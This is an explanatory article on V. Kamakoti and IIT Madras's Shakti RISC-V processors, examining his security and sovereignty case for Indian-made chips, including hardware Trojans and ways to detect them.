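# V. Kamakoti, the Shakti processors and the case for homegrown chips in sovereign AI

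## Kamakoti, the RISE group and the Shakti processors

V. Kamakoti is an Indian computer architect and the director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. He and a group of students and project staff there developed Shakti, a family of open-source processors designed in India. His main stated reason for the work is security, because a buyer can test what an imported processor does but cannot rule out that it also does something else. He concludes that every country should have its own processor. The same concern applies to sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computing a country controls to a stated degree, because the models may run on imported chips.

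Kamakoti was still director of IIT Madras in November 2026, when Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026) reported on a paper he released. The Reconfigurable Intelligent Systems Engineering (RISE) group, which he headed in the computer science department, developed Shakti. According to *V. Kamakoti*, a profile from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), the commerce ministry made him head of its AI Task Force. He also sits on the National Security Advisory Board, which supplies long-term analysis to India's National Security Council. The Tribune's *National Security Advisory Board revamped, ex-R&AW chief Alok Joshi appointed head* lists him among the 2025 members as "Prof K Kamakoti"; StratNews Global used the same wrong initial for an earlier board, but added "from IIT Madras". Kamakoti knows the subject well, but he also has a stake in it,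 because he makes the security case for Indian chips while advising the government on security, and his group took government money to design the chips.

G. S. Madhusudan, a senior project adviser, coordinated Shakti with Kamakoti, and Neel Gala, who joined as a PhD student, became its technical lead. *SHAKTI*, the team's technical article by Gala, Madhusudan and colleagues, also lists eleven full-time staff and three students. In *An ARM killer from IIT, Madras?* (Sharma, 2017), Gala said he had turned down a well-paid job at a large chip company. He said that while sitting in its cafeteria among a hundred other PhDs, he realised that Shakti was the only thing that set him apart from them.

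An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the list of instructions a processor can execute. Programmers' tools translate software into those instructions, so two processors with quite different circuits can run the same program if they implement the same ISA. A core is the part of a chip that executes the instructions. When a team finishes a design, it sends the files to a fab, a factory that makes chips. Engineers call this step tape-out. Each fab works at one or more process nodes, which are generations of chipmaking technology named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips.

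### From OpenPOWER to RISC-V

The group first tried POWER, an ISA that IBM had opened to outsiders as OpenPOWER. The Shakti processors take their name from it, since "shakti" is Sanskrit for power. But OpenPOWER "was not as open as we thought", Kamakoti said in *SHAKTI*, an interview with the campus magazine T5E. It came with a lot of code and inherited features that the group would have had to learn first, and it did not suit academic work.

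Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had meanwhile begun RISC-V, an ISA that anyone may use without a licence fee. RISE Lab's *SHAKTI Processors Overview*, a set of project slides, dates the start of RISC-V to 2010 and its release as an open standard to 2014. According to the same slides, Berkeley approached the group about adopting it. IIT Madras became a founding member of the RISC-V Foundation.

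Gala and colleagues also had technical reasons for choosing RISC-V. They wanted a small fixed set of instructions with room for optional and custom ones, compact programs for small devices, and support for high-precision arithmetic. Of the free ISAs they compared, only RISC-V met all three requirements. It is also much smaller than ARMv8, an ISA from the British company Arm, which matters a great deal for a team of a few dozen people. They count about 40 base instructions in RISC-V, against 1,070 in ARMv8, whose documentation runs to 5,778 pages.

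RISC-V is only a specification, so anyone who adopts it still has to design the circuits, and they may keep that design secret. Shakti's openness therefore depends on the group's own decision to publish its designs.

Published start dates for the project range from the early 2000s to 2014, mostly because people count different events as the start. The earliest date comes from Sandeep Shukla, the director of IIIT Hyderabad, who told India Today that Kamakoti was working on the RISC-V-based Shakti "back in the early 2000s" (reproduced in IIIT Hyderabad, 2026). That cannot be right as it stands, since RISC-V did not exist yet, but Shukla may have had older work in mind. In *We Will Be Competitive With Equivalent ARM Cores, Better In Some Respects*, Madhusudan told Dutta that the institute had a long history of processor research but that the Shakti programme began around 2012. Kamakoti also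 says the group conceived the project in 2012, or in 2012–13 according to his early 2019 interview with Hebbar in *Building India's Processor Ecosystem*. The project's stated goal was a commercially viable processor ecosystem by 2020. RISE Lab's timeline begins in 2013, with the comparison of ISAs. Gala and colleagues date the "SHAKTI Processor Program" to 2014, the year RISC-V became an open standard. A decision in 2012 and a formal programme from 2014 would fit nearly all of these dates.

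Kamakoti told Digitimes Asia, in an interview republished as IIT Madras' *India's homegrown microprocessors claim 'generation minus one' benchmarking*, that students had largely run the work without funding from 2013 to 2017. The first grant, close to one million dollars, came in late 2017 to pay for three chips. The main funder was MeitY, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Kamakoti told T5E that the MeitY grant was around 11 crore (110 million) rupees, then worth nearer 1.6 million dollars, so the two figures may cover different periods. An alumnus gave about another million dollars for a research centre. These are small sums for processor development. Sharma cites reports of 45 million dollars for a parallel effort at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body.

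### The E, C and I classes

Madhusudan described to Dutta a planned family of processors for everything from door locks and smartcards to supercomputers, with a letter for each class. RISE Lab lists three of these classes, E, C and I, as base processors. They differ mainly in their pipelines. A processor splits the handling of each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, so it can work on several instructions at once. With more stages, each stage does less per clock tick, so the clock can run faster, but a wrong guess about which instruction comes next wastes more work.

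The E-class is a microcontroller with three pipeline stages, for devices such as sensors and smartcards. The I-class has twelve stages and is for general-purpose computing. It can start up to four instructions at a time and execute them out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready. When Menon (2019) presented the cores at a RISC-V showcase, the I-class was still in progress. RISE Lab's later slides describe a version 2.0, but none of the chips on the project's website contains an I-class core.

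Most of the attention has gone to the C-class, a configurable 64-bit, five-stage, in-order core. "64-bit" refers to the width of the numbers and memory addresses it handles, and "in-order" means that it takes instructions in the sequence in which the program lists them. Gala and colleagues go through the five stages:

1. **Fetch** gets the next instruction from memory. If that instruction is a conditional jump, a branch predictor guesses which way the program will go.
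2. **Decode** works out what the instruction asks for and reads the numbers it needs from the core's registers.
3. **Execute** does the arithmetic and checks whether the branch guess was right.
4. **Memory** completes any reading or writing of data.
5. **Write-back** stores the result. If an earlier stage flagged an error, this stage empties the pipeline and sends the processor to the code that deals with it.

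The designers often chose small circuits over fast ones. A multiplication takes between one and eight clock cycles and a division up to 64, because the core reuses the same hardware step by step. The core is configurable, so users can choose whether to include the branch predictor, the caches (small fast memories next to the core) or the unit for fractional numbers before they generate the circuit. Menon also lists a 32-bit variant. The C-class has since changed, and RISE Lab's slides now show six stages.

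### Bluespec and the BSD licence

The group wrote its processors in Bluespec System Verilog, which describes circuits at a higher level than the usual industry languages, Verilog and VHDL. Gala compared the change to moving from assembly language to C. Everything in Bluespec can become a circuit, whereas Verilog includes constructs that work only in simulation. A designer can also write one parameterized module and generate many variants from it, which is how a single C-class source can produce many different cores.

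Bluespec also helped with testing. Gala and colleagues estimate that verification takes 60–65% of processor development time. The Bluespec compiler produces a C model of the design that runs eight to ten times faster than standard Verilog simulators. The team ran randomly generated programs on its core and compared the core's state after every instruction with that of a trusted simulator.

The hardware designs carry a three-part BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Kamakoti contrasted this with the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which, he told T5E, users have to report their modifications. (The GPL actually requires people who distribute a modified version to supply its source code.) He was thinking of what Indians call strategic agencies, such as defence and nuclear bodies, when he said "you need not tell us what you did with this". He also wanted start-ups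 to build products on Shakti and keep the profits, and he told Hebbar that the institute expected no revenue from it. One drawback, which he does not mention in either interview, is that a company can sell a modified Shakti core without showing its customers the changes, so products built on the group's open code may not be open themselves.

### The three test chips

Three test chips took Shakti from code to silicon. The figures below come from the Shakti project's website, except for Moushik's year.

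| Chip | Core | Year | Fab | Node | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risecreek | C-class | 2018 (July) | Intel, Oregon | 22 nm | 350 MHz |
| Rimo | C-class | 2018 (October) | SCL, near Chandigarh | 180 nm | 70 MHz |
| Moushik | E-class | 2020 | SCL, near Chandigarh | 180 nm | 75–100 MHz |

SCL is the Semiconductor Laboratory, a government fab. The 2018 dates are shipping dates. IIT Madras (2020) announced on 24 September 2020 that Moushik had booted, and RISE Lab's timeline dates the tape-out to 2019.

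Intel made the first 300 Risecreek chips free of charge, The Hindu reported, and the Indian company HCL Technologies turned the design into a physical layout. Hebbar's interview mistakenly gives Chandigarh as the place where Intel made the chips. Kamakoti told T5E that it was Oregon, and The Hindu reported the same. The 350 MHz figure is the design maximum, and AB Open reported 320 MHz in operation.

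Rimo uses much the same core as Risecreek, but its older node makes it larger and slower. It has nine times the area, though larger caches and more on-chip memory explain part of the difference, and it runs at a fifth of the speed. Kamakoti told T5E that about 100 MHz was the best that 180 nm could offer, or 150–200 MHz if SCL could put the clock on the chip. That limit seems to reflect SCL's process combined with these designs rather than 180 nm in general, since Intel sold 1 GHz Pentium III processors made at 180 nm in 2000.

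The sources also differ on which operating systems the chips ran. Kamakoti told Hebbar that both 2018 chips ran Linux. The project's website lists Linux for Risecreek but only FreeRTOS, a much smaller operating system for embedded devices, for Rimo.

The chips came about two years late, as press reports in January 2016 had put the tape-out in that summer. Both 2018 chips worked at the first attempt, although the team had never made a microprocessor. Kamakoti said that nothing he had taught in 16 years of computer architecture courses would have tangibly helped anyone carry out such a project. SCL has since made another Shakti chip, for India's space agency.

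### "India's first microprocessor"

*IIT-Madras develops ‘India’s first microprocessor’, Shakti* appeared in the Oman Observer in 2018, and CeRAI's profile includes a version of the headline's claim. Madhusudan had contradicted it a year earlier. He told Sharma that India had been developing processors for nearly 20 years, and that Shakti was new in its systematic effort to build a whole family of processors and spread it across the country.

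Most other Indian designs came after Shakti, so they weaken the claim less than one might expect. PIB's *DHRUV64* (2025), a background note from the government's Press Information Bureau, dates IIT Bombay's AJIT to 2018, the same year as Shakti. It dates Vikram, a processor for space missions, to 2025, along with THEJAS64 from C-DAC, the body behind the Vega processors. The note also calls C-DAC's DHRUV64 "India's first", but only as a homegrown 1.0 GHz, 64-bit, dual-core microprocessor.

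According to the Oman Observer, IIT Madras made a narrower claim in 2018, that Shakti was the first RISC-V microprocessor completely designed and made in India. That can only apply to Rimo, since Intel made Risecreek in the United States. The claim is consistent with PIB's account, in which C-DAC's first RISC-V chip was made at a fab in Malaysia and its second, THEJAS64, at SCL.

### "Generation minus one"

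Kamakoti told Digitimes Asia that Shakti and Vega were at "generation minus one" compared with the latest microprocessors, meaning they had achieved what those processors did two to three years earlier. He added that they came very close to contemporary processors on benchmarks like CoreMark and in some cases beat them.

CoreMark is a small test program for embedded processors, the kind found in appliances and industrial controllers. It works through lists, multiplies small matrices, steps through a state machine and computes checksums. The score is the number of rounds completed per second. The program is small enough to put little load on the memory system, and it does no floating-point arithmetic. Engineers often divide the score by the clock speed to compare designs. RISE Lab reports 2.91 CoreMark per MHz for the C-class.

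The one direct comparison with a named rival uses Dhrystone, an older and equally small test. Risecreek scored 1.68 per MHz against 1.57 for Arm's Cortex-A5, according to The Hindu. That is a 7% lead over a low-end core that Arm announced in 2009. The group intends the C-class to compete with two newer Arm cores, the Cortex-A35 and A55, but its slides contain no scores for them.

Scores per megahertz also leave out clock speed. The project's website gives Rimo and Risecreek the same 1.68 per megahertz, but that means a total score of about 118 for Rimo at 70 MHz and 588 for Risecreek at 350 MHz. Kamakoti acknowledged this when he said that benchmarks depend on the silicon used. His claim is believable for small embedded cores if performance is compared per clock cycle. He offered no evidence for the processors in current phones, laptops or servers, and the project's list includes no test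 chip for the I-class, the design meant for that kind of work. Madhusudan was more careful, telling Dutta that he expected Shakti to be competitive with equivalent Arm cores, perhaps behind in one or two areas, and that the team would know better after wider adoption.

### ParaShakti

In the 2019 interview with Hebbar, Kamakoti described the next step as a supercomputing chip called ParaShakti, short for Parallel Shakti. It would have 32 to 64 cores, each running "easily" at something like 2.5 GHz, about seven times Risecreek's speed. He said the group could already build a prototype for a million dollars using FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

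No ParaShakti chip appears among the project's tape-outs. RISE Lab's slides, whose timeline runs to 2024, include a "Multicore Shakti" that links several C-class cores and keeps their caches consistent. The group has tried it on FPGA prototyping boards. It may have developed from the ParaShakti idea, but the slides never mention that name and give no core count or clock speed.

Param Shakti is a 3.1-petaflop supercomputing facility, separate from the similarly named processors, that opened at the institute in January 2026, according to IIT Madras' *MeitY Secretary Shri S. Krishnan launches ‘Param Shakti’ Supercomputing facility* (2026). It houses one of C-DAC's PARAM Rudra machines. In an answer about its supercomputing programme, the government told the Parliament of India that working with industry partners to develop an Indian processor for such machines was "being contemplated".

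## Whether an imported chip can be trusted

Kamakoti has argued in several interviews, including one with Business Line after the Moushik announcement, that no test can rule out unwanted functions in an imported chip. In Outlook Business' *Reversing Brain Drain Is Crucial For India's Tech Self-Reliance*, he applied the point to manufacturing, saying that India risks using "black-box components" unless it fully controls fabrication. He uses the term for chips whose behaviour buyers can test but whose design they cannot inspect.

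The argument has four premises:

1. Tests can show that a chip does what its buyer wants.
2. Tests cannot show that it does nothing else.
3. An imported chip is a black box.
4. A chip designed at home from open source is not.

The conclusion is that sensitive systems, such as those in defence, need homegrown chips.

Kamakoti gave the first three premises in his own words to T5E. The evidence for the fourth is more scattered. Business Line paraphrased him as saying that an indigenous processor is not a black box. He told Hebbar that an open-source environment lets people build boxes with "absolutely no blind spots". In a technical article, he, Gala and colleagues made the slightly more careful claim that open source makes it extremely difficult for outsiders to add backdoors and Trojans. When T5E asked him how an open-source design stays secure, he talked mostly about the licence and custom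 versions for strategic agencies, and added "we believe that it is secure".

### Backdoors, Trojans and flaws

A hardware backdoor is a function that someone has hidden in a chip to gain access or control. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. A Trojan can serve as a backdoor, but it might also just slow the chip down or destroy it. A manufacturer can also include a backdoor in its own official design, without anyone tampering with the chip.

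An accidental flaw can do as much damage as either. Spectre and Meltdown are the best-known examples in processors. Designers had made chips faster by having them start on instructions before it was clear whether the program would need them, which unintentionally let programs read memory that should have been off limits.

*A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024), written for the Indian policy think tank the Takshashila Institution, separates backdoors from flaws mainly by intent. That distinction is hard to apply because examining a circuit rarely reveals why someone designed it that way. Sahu describes "bugdoors", weaknesses that an attacker plants on purpose but disguises as ordinary mistakes.

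### A trigger that tests would miss

Most Trojans have a trigger and a payload. In a processor, the trigger might be an added circuit that compares the number in one register with a secret 64-bit value. If the two match, the payload gives the running program full control of the machine. Otherwise nothing happens. The comparison takes about a hundred logic gates, in a chip that may have millions.

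There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. A thousand chips working in parallel would cut that to seven months, but the attacker could then require two secret values in a row, which multiplies the work by another 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The tester would also have to know which register to use and notice that something had happened.

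Kamakoti is right that testing a chip's behaviour cannot rule out a hidden function, but this is just as true of an Indian chip. The random programs that the Shakti team ran on its own core would almost certainly have missed the trigger for such a function too. Whether a chip can be trusted therefore depends on whether its owner has some other way of checking it.

Whether an imported chip can be trusted depends more on whether its design is open than on where it comes from. India can inspect a foreign open-source core as easily as Shakti, and an Indian company can sell a closed processor, even one based on Shakti. The vendor's nationality still matters because, as Sahu notes, a government can compel a chip vendor to build in a backdoor, and India has more to fear from a foreign government's orders than from its own.

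### From source code to silicon

Open source shows what the designers wrote, but a lot happens between that and a finished chip. Software tools translate the source into logic gates and then into a physical layout. A fab turns the layout into masks and uses them to print the circuits. Another company may then cut up the wafer and package the chips. Sahu finds possible points of attack at every stage:

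- **Design:** a rogue engineer, a circuit block bought from another company, or a compromised design tool could add a Trojan.
- **Fabrication:** someone could alter the masks, the wiring, or the doping, meaning the impurities that set how each transistor behaves.
- **Packaging and assembly:** someone could swap the chip for a malicious one or add a component to the circuit board.

Sahu considers Trojans harder to insert during fabrication than during design, because the attacker needs access to the manufacturing process and detailed knowledge of the layout. This supports Kamakoti's case, since open source helps most at the design stage. But Gala and colleagues advertise that users can plug proprietary blocks into Shakti, so a chip built on it may be only partly open, with an open core but a closed memory controller, for example.

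The group's own work shows how a tool can change a design without anyone noticing. In *PARAM*, Arsath K F, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) studied how much information a Shakti C-class core leaks through its power consumption during encryption. They found leaks from the floating-point unit, even though the encryption program did no floating-point arithmetic. The Bluespec compiler had swapped the order of two components, so the core was copying secret data into units that had no use for it. The program still gave the right answers, and reading the Bluespec source would not have revealed the problem. The change was accidental, but an attacker could build a tool that makes the same kind of change deliberately.

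Kamakoti told Hebbar that his group was working on an open-source design tool, which he called "essential for security reasons". He said the group was also helping to build an open tool flow for SCL, the government fab, through a project started by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He told Outlook Business that India urgently needs its own fabs for national security. He welcomed the Tata Group's planned 28 nm fab and wanted SCL to move from 180 nm to 90 or even 45 nm.

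Both measures would help, but some tampering could still go undetected. Open tools are safer only if somebody competent checks them, and they run on computers whose processors are mostly imported. A domestic fab keeps the design away from foreign manufacturers, and the government can vet the staff, but one insider with access to the layout files may still be able to add a backdoor. In 2018 IIT Madras said, according to the Oman Observer, that designing and making chips in India reduces the risk of backdoors and Trojans, which is more accurate than saying it eliminates the risk.

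### Looking for Trojans

A buyer who does not trust the fab can open some of the chips and inspect them. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on electron-microscope images of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. They looked for swapped standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Their software located the metal contacts in each cell and compared their pattern with the one the cell should have.

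It caught every swapped cell in the images, at all four nodes. But the earlier team that produced the images had chosen its swaps at random. A competent attacker would choose cells that look alike, and Dorschel and colleagues found such cells in every library they examined. Most of the pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The researchers used these pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core. The backdoor gives a program privileges it should not have, and this kind of inspection would miss it.

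The 28 nm library was markedly worse than the others. This is a slight concern for India because the planned Tata fab is to use that node, though its cells may differ from those in the study. A simple remedy is to leave the look-alike cells out of sensitive designs, but only the designer can do that. The buyer of a closed chip doesn't even have the layout to compare the images with.

This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They write that no practical defence is feasible against an attacker with unrestricted control of the fab.

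Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposes a less invasive check that photographs a chip's circuits from behind while the chip is still in the finished product. A lightly modified digital camera can do this because silicon is transparent to infrared light. The method only resolves features of about a micron (1,000 nm), so it can reveal a large extra block but not a few altered gates. Huang relies on self-tests to detect the smaller changes.

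Other methods check a chip's design code rather than the finished chip. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model trained on hardware code to turn each circuit module into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier to identify the modules with Trojans. The method reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed Trojans and no false alarms. It scored up to 0.93 on the harder task of finding the exact lines of Trojan code.

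Those results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans in the dataset, and about 80% of the modules contained one. A real processor would have very few, and their author would be trying to hide them. A detector like this could still be useful if it made mistakes. The C-class core that Arsath K F and colleagues studied had 430 modules, so if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, engineers would have about four extra modules to read.

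In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a processor should do, and a computer checks a proof that the design does this for every possible input. Because the proof does not go through the values one at a time, it would expose the 64-bit trigger without 585 years of testing. But it covers only the behaviour that the engineers thought to specify, and it cannot detect changes the fab makes afterwards. *Securing the Shakti Processors* (Menon, 2019) listed formal verification as future work.

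Xiao and colleagues' detector, formal verification, and Dorschel and colleagues' inspection all require the chip's design. The best argument for the fourth premise is that publishing a design allows checks that the buyer of a closed chip cannot carry out, although it does not make the chip safe.

### Evidence of real cases

Researchers have shown many times that hardware Trojans are possible. A2, a 2016 design, needs only one malicious component among billions. But Sahu found a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed cases outside the laboratory, and the cases people usually cite are all doubtful in some way.

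The strongest example is probably the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip from Actel (later Microsemi) used in military and industrial equipment. Researchers at Cambridge University extracted a secret key by analysing the chip's emissions while it ran. With the key they could read the chip's configuration, change its other keys or permanently damage it. The function that allowed this was certainly in the silicon itself, but according to Sahu it is unclear whether the manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain put it there. A leftover test feature could look much the same as a deliberate backdoor.

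The most famous case is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon strongly denied it, and later investigations by security researchers and government agencies did not support the story. The attack Bloomberg described altered the circuit board, so a trusted processor alone would not have prevented it.

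Sahu also counts some features that manufacturers acknowledge. Intel has built its Management Engine into nearly all its chipsets since 2008. This small separate computer can access memory and the network, and it keeps running when the main machine is off. Intel says it is for remote administration and denies that it is a backdoor. But its code is proprietary, for a long time owners could neither audit it nor turn it off, and researchers have found exploitable vulnerabilities in it. I think the Management Engine supports Kamakoti's argument better than the Supermicro story does, because it doesn't depend on a secret plot.

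John Deere's remote "kill switch" for stolen tractors is a similar case. According to news reports that Sahu cites, Russian troops who took farm equipment from Ukraine in 2022 found that it had been disabled remotely.

Ordinary flaws are far better documented than backdoors. Spectre and Meltdown alone affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors in billions of devices, and Menon lists two similar attacks, Foreshadow and ZombieLoad. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because backdoors, unlike mistakes, are deliberately hidden. Sahu adds that chip companies are reluctant to disclose such problems, and that backdoors are expensive and risky, so attackers would probably save them for a few valuable targets.

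If that is right, the operators of a nuclear plant or a defence network have much more reason to worry than the owner of a washing machine. Kamakoti's argument is therefore strongest for what he calls strategic uses. In consumer electronics, ordinary flaws are the more likely problem, and a homegrown chip can have those too.

Indian officials are taking the threat seriously. IIIT Hyderabad's announcement *Prof. Sandeep K Shukla* (2025) describes a new advisory group on the security of CCTV systems, with a member from the Intelligence Bureau. The group's tasks include studying "documented cases of embedded Trojan malware" in components from "countries of concern". The announcement lists no cases, and "embedded Trojan malware" could mean malicious software in the cameras rather than altered chips.

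### Security features in Shakti

Kamakoti does not claim that a processor is secure just because it is Indian. He told Hebbar that cryptography is "only 5%" of security and that his group wanted to build protection into the processor. Much of that work deals with memory errors in programs written in C. These programs use pointers, numbers that give a location in memory. A faulty program may follow a pointer past the end of the data it belongs to, or keep using it after releasing that memory. Attackers can exploit either mistake to take over a device.

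*Shakti-T* (2017), by Menon, Kamakoti and three colleagues, describes a processor that adds a one-bit tag to every word of memory to mark it as a pointer or ordinary data. Each pointer also carries an identification number, which the processor uses to look up in a table the first and last addresses the pointer may use. The tags let the processor catch nonsensical operations. It lets a program add a number to a pointer, which gives another pointer, but raises an error if the program tries to multiply one.

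In *SHAKTI-MS*, Das, Unnithan and colleagues (2019) dropped the tags and the table to simplify the hardware and software. Their processor uses 128-bit "fat pointers". Each holds an address, its limits and a hash, which is a short number computed from a random value stored next to the data. Suppose a program has two pointers to space it has reserved for ten integers. If it tries to read an eleventh integer, the address is outside the limits and the processor raises an error. If it releases the space through one pointer, the random value changes, so the hash in the other pointer no longer matches and the program cannot use that pointer either.

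A modified compiler inserts these checks automatically. Programs ran 13% slower on average and their code grew by 11%, while the clock speed stayed the same. Das and colleagues tried the system on about 1,100 small test programs, some correct and some vulnerable, and it caught all the errors they had designed it to catch. It missed some errors in multithreaded programs and some overflows from one part of a data structure into another. Shakti-T seems to have caused less slowdown, though Menon's slides give a delay of at least 1.5% and Das and colleagues list 0%.

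PARAM, the hardened C-class core that Arsath K F and colleagues built, protects against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. The power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is handling, so someone with enough recordings of it can work out a secret key. On the ordinary core, the attack recovered an encryption key after 62,319 recordings. PARAM scrambles the data in its registers and caches, and the same attack failed after a million recordings, though the arithmetic unit still leaked information. The protection increased the design from about 51,000 to 73,000 lookup tables (the basic building blocks of an FPGA) and reduced its maximum clock speed from 48 to 33 MHz.

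None of these measures would stop a Trojan that someone added in the fab. They protect against faulty software and people with physical access to the device, which are more common problems.

The group ran PARAM on an FPGA and evaluated Shakti-MS with design tools, so neither result comes from a manufactured chip. In 2019 Menon listed combining the protections as future work. Kamakoti (2022) reported in *Design of SHAKTI based secure Microprocessor* that the C-class had physical memory protection, which restricts the regions of memory a program can reach, and hardware support for dividing software into isolated compartments. His group had also added "high assurance boot", which is meant to ensure that a device starts only with software it has verified. On an FPGA, the group had demonstrated an Indian separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs apart.

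## What makes a chip indigenous and a country sovereign

Kamakoti wants Indian processors for bargaining power as well as security. In a January 2025 interview, Outlook Business' *Education Budget Must Double Every 3 Years, Says Veezhinathan Kamakoti*, he said technology sovereignty means having "at least a set of things" to use in negotiations, so that India gets "equal status in terms of technology". He said countries get there by inventing and patenting technology and then getting it into global standards. He thought the size of the Indian market should help, because a country with a billion smartphone users ought to have a say in smartphone standards.

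This is a fairly modest aim. A country can negotiate as an equal while importing most of its technology if it makes a few things others want, or could manage without some of what they sell. Self-sufficiency would mean making everything at home, which no country does for advanced chips. But Kamakoti has sometimes asked for more than bargaining power. He told Hebbar that "nothing in the country should stop because of lack of technology". In September 2025, according to DT Next's *Start making solutions which are indigenous*, he called for "technology independence" by 2047, the centenary of India's independence from Britain.

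India can bargain with a foreign supplier only if its own chips are good enough that the supplier might lose the sale. It needs a substitute for every critical import to keep everything running, but some of those substitutes could be slow and expensive. A 180 nm processor won't take sales from a company that makes phone chips, but it might keep a power station's controls working.

Bhattacharya's *Why Tech Sovereignty is Important* instead defines sovereignty by access to technology. His example is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges. By his account, the United States did not own all the technology involved but could get access to it. On this view, a country might do as well with cooperative allies as with its own factories. But that access lasts only as long as the allies cooperate, and Kamakoti wants protection in case they stop.

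### Supply, obsolescence and fit

Several of Kamakoti's arguments would hold even if every imported chip were free of backdoors.

One is about supply. He told Outlook Business that India might not get priority at foreign fabs when larger customers place bulk, long-term orders. Carmakers had this problem in 2021, when fabs busy with consumer electronics could not make enough chips for them. But a commercial fab in India would have the same reason to prefer large orders, so a start-up or a space agency might not do much better there. A state-owned fab like SCL can put such customers first if it has the capacity.

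Suppliers also discontinue old products. The user then has to buy a new processor and reconfigure the whole system around it, Kamakoti told Business Line. This matters most for equipment that stays in service for decades. With an open design, the user can have the same processor made again or load it onto an FPGA. By 2022, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, a nuclear research centre at Kalpakkam near Chennai, had run an FPGA version of Shakti for well over a year, which gives it some protection against obsolescence.

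Business Line also paraphrases Kamakoti as saying that security clearance for a processor in strategic use can take as long as 15 years. This is his own worst-case figure, and a homegrown processor would need some clearance too. But if the figure is anywhere near right, it makes the previous problem worse, because the manufacturer could easily discontinue a chip before anyone was allowed to use it.

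Kamakoti's last argument is that imported processors make users adapt their needs to the chip, which he compares to "cutting the foot to fit the shoe". He gave Hebbar the example of division by zero, where many processors only set a flag and rely on software to check it. In a safety-critical system, he would want the processor to jump to error-handling code immediately. Standard RISC-V does not do this for whole numbers either, but anyone with an open core can add it.

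This is a good argument for open designs, but Indian engineers could modify an open core from Berkeley as freely as one from Chennai. An industry analyst also told Sharma that Arm had started a programme to help companies make custom chips at low cost.

### The 50-cent chip

India can already buy plenty of cheap processors, which is an obvious objection to making its own. Kamakoti replied to Business Line that the cost depends on scale. If India could make a million of its own chips, he said, they could sell for 50 cents each, the same as imported ones.

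That would only match the import price, so buyers would still need another reason to switch. The budget is also tight, although Shakti's free core helps. A million chips at 50 cents bring in 500,000 dollars, which has to cover masks, wafers, packaging, testing and the seller's engineers.

It may be possible to sell a million chips. Madhusudan told Sharma in 2017 that the team was talking to an organisation that made close to a million fans a month, and energy-efficient fans need a small processor to run the motor. But a fan maker has little reason to redesign its product around an untried chip at the same price, and the chip will not reach that price until somebody orders it in bulk. Kamakoti wants large companies to help by giving start-ups purchase orders of 10 to 30 lakh rupees, or roughly 12,000 to 35,000 dollars. At 50 cents a chip, selling a million would take about 14 orders of the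 largest size.

He also told Business Line that if Indian chips supplied a large part of the home market, India could make better use of its purchasing power abroad. A buyer with an alternative can bargain harder, which connects the cost argument to his definition of sovereignty. But the whole country would benefit while the fan maker would bear the trouble of switching, so this is a better argument for public subsidy than for private investment.

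Private investors have been cautious. In Analytics India Magazine's *The SHAKTI-Man of India*, Kamakoti said that chips are "a very costly affair" and that cheaper alternatives are always available, although he thought India was closing the gap. He said he was "only Saraswati, not Lakshmi" for the start-ups, meaning he could offer them knowledge but not money.

### The IRIS chip, step by step

The most thoroughly Indian Shakti chip is IRIS, a controller for the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). IIT Madras (2025) announced in February 2025 that it had booted, and said that the work "was done completely in India". The announcement goes through the steps:

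| Step | Who did it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Original idea | ISRO Inertial Systems Unit | Thiruvananthapuram |
| Chip design | IIT Madras | Chennai |
| Fabrication, at 180 nm | SCL | Near Chandigarh |
| Packaging | Tata Advanced Systems | Karnataka |
| Circuit board manufacture | PCB Power | Gujarat |
| Board assembly | Syrma SGS | Chennai |
| Software and first boot | IIT Madras | Chennai |

ISRO and IIT Madras wrote the specification together. They extended the Shakti core with fault-tolerant memories, hardware for trigonometry, and watchdog timers, which restart a system that has stopped responding. Kamakoti gave Outlook Business almost the same account, but said the board was assembled at IIT Madras and mentioned a Chennai company called "Zema", which is probably a mishearing of Syrma. ISRO planned to flight-test a product based on the chip.

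Kamakoti took IRIS as further proof that "the complete semiconductor ecosystem and expertise exists within our country". IRIS does show that Indian organisations can carry out every step in the table at 180 nm. But the table doesn't include the tools they used, and many chipmaking tools come from abroad.

Indian chip designers still depend on foreign suppliers of design software, despite the work of Kamakoti's group on open-source tools. Kamakoti thanked one such supplier, the American company Synopsys, for its help with the first Shakti chips. Indian chip factories also rely on foreign companies for equipment. SCL has turned to the American company Applied Materials for automation, and the Tata Group's planned fab will use technology from ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto wafers.

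Designers who want anything much finer than 180 nm also have to go abroad for now, as the Shakti group did for Risecreek, which Intel made at 22 nm. C-DAC had another "indigenous" chip, the government's DHRUV64, made in Taiwan at 28 nm, according to an EE Times article on Design & Reuse. CNX Software's *VEGA AS2161 "DHRUV64"* (2025) notes that designing a processor and manufacturing one are different stages in a country's progress. An official factsheet covered in IANS's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026) counts a 12 nm chip among India's successes, although no Indian fab offers that node.

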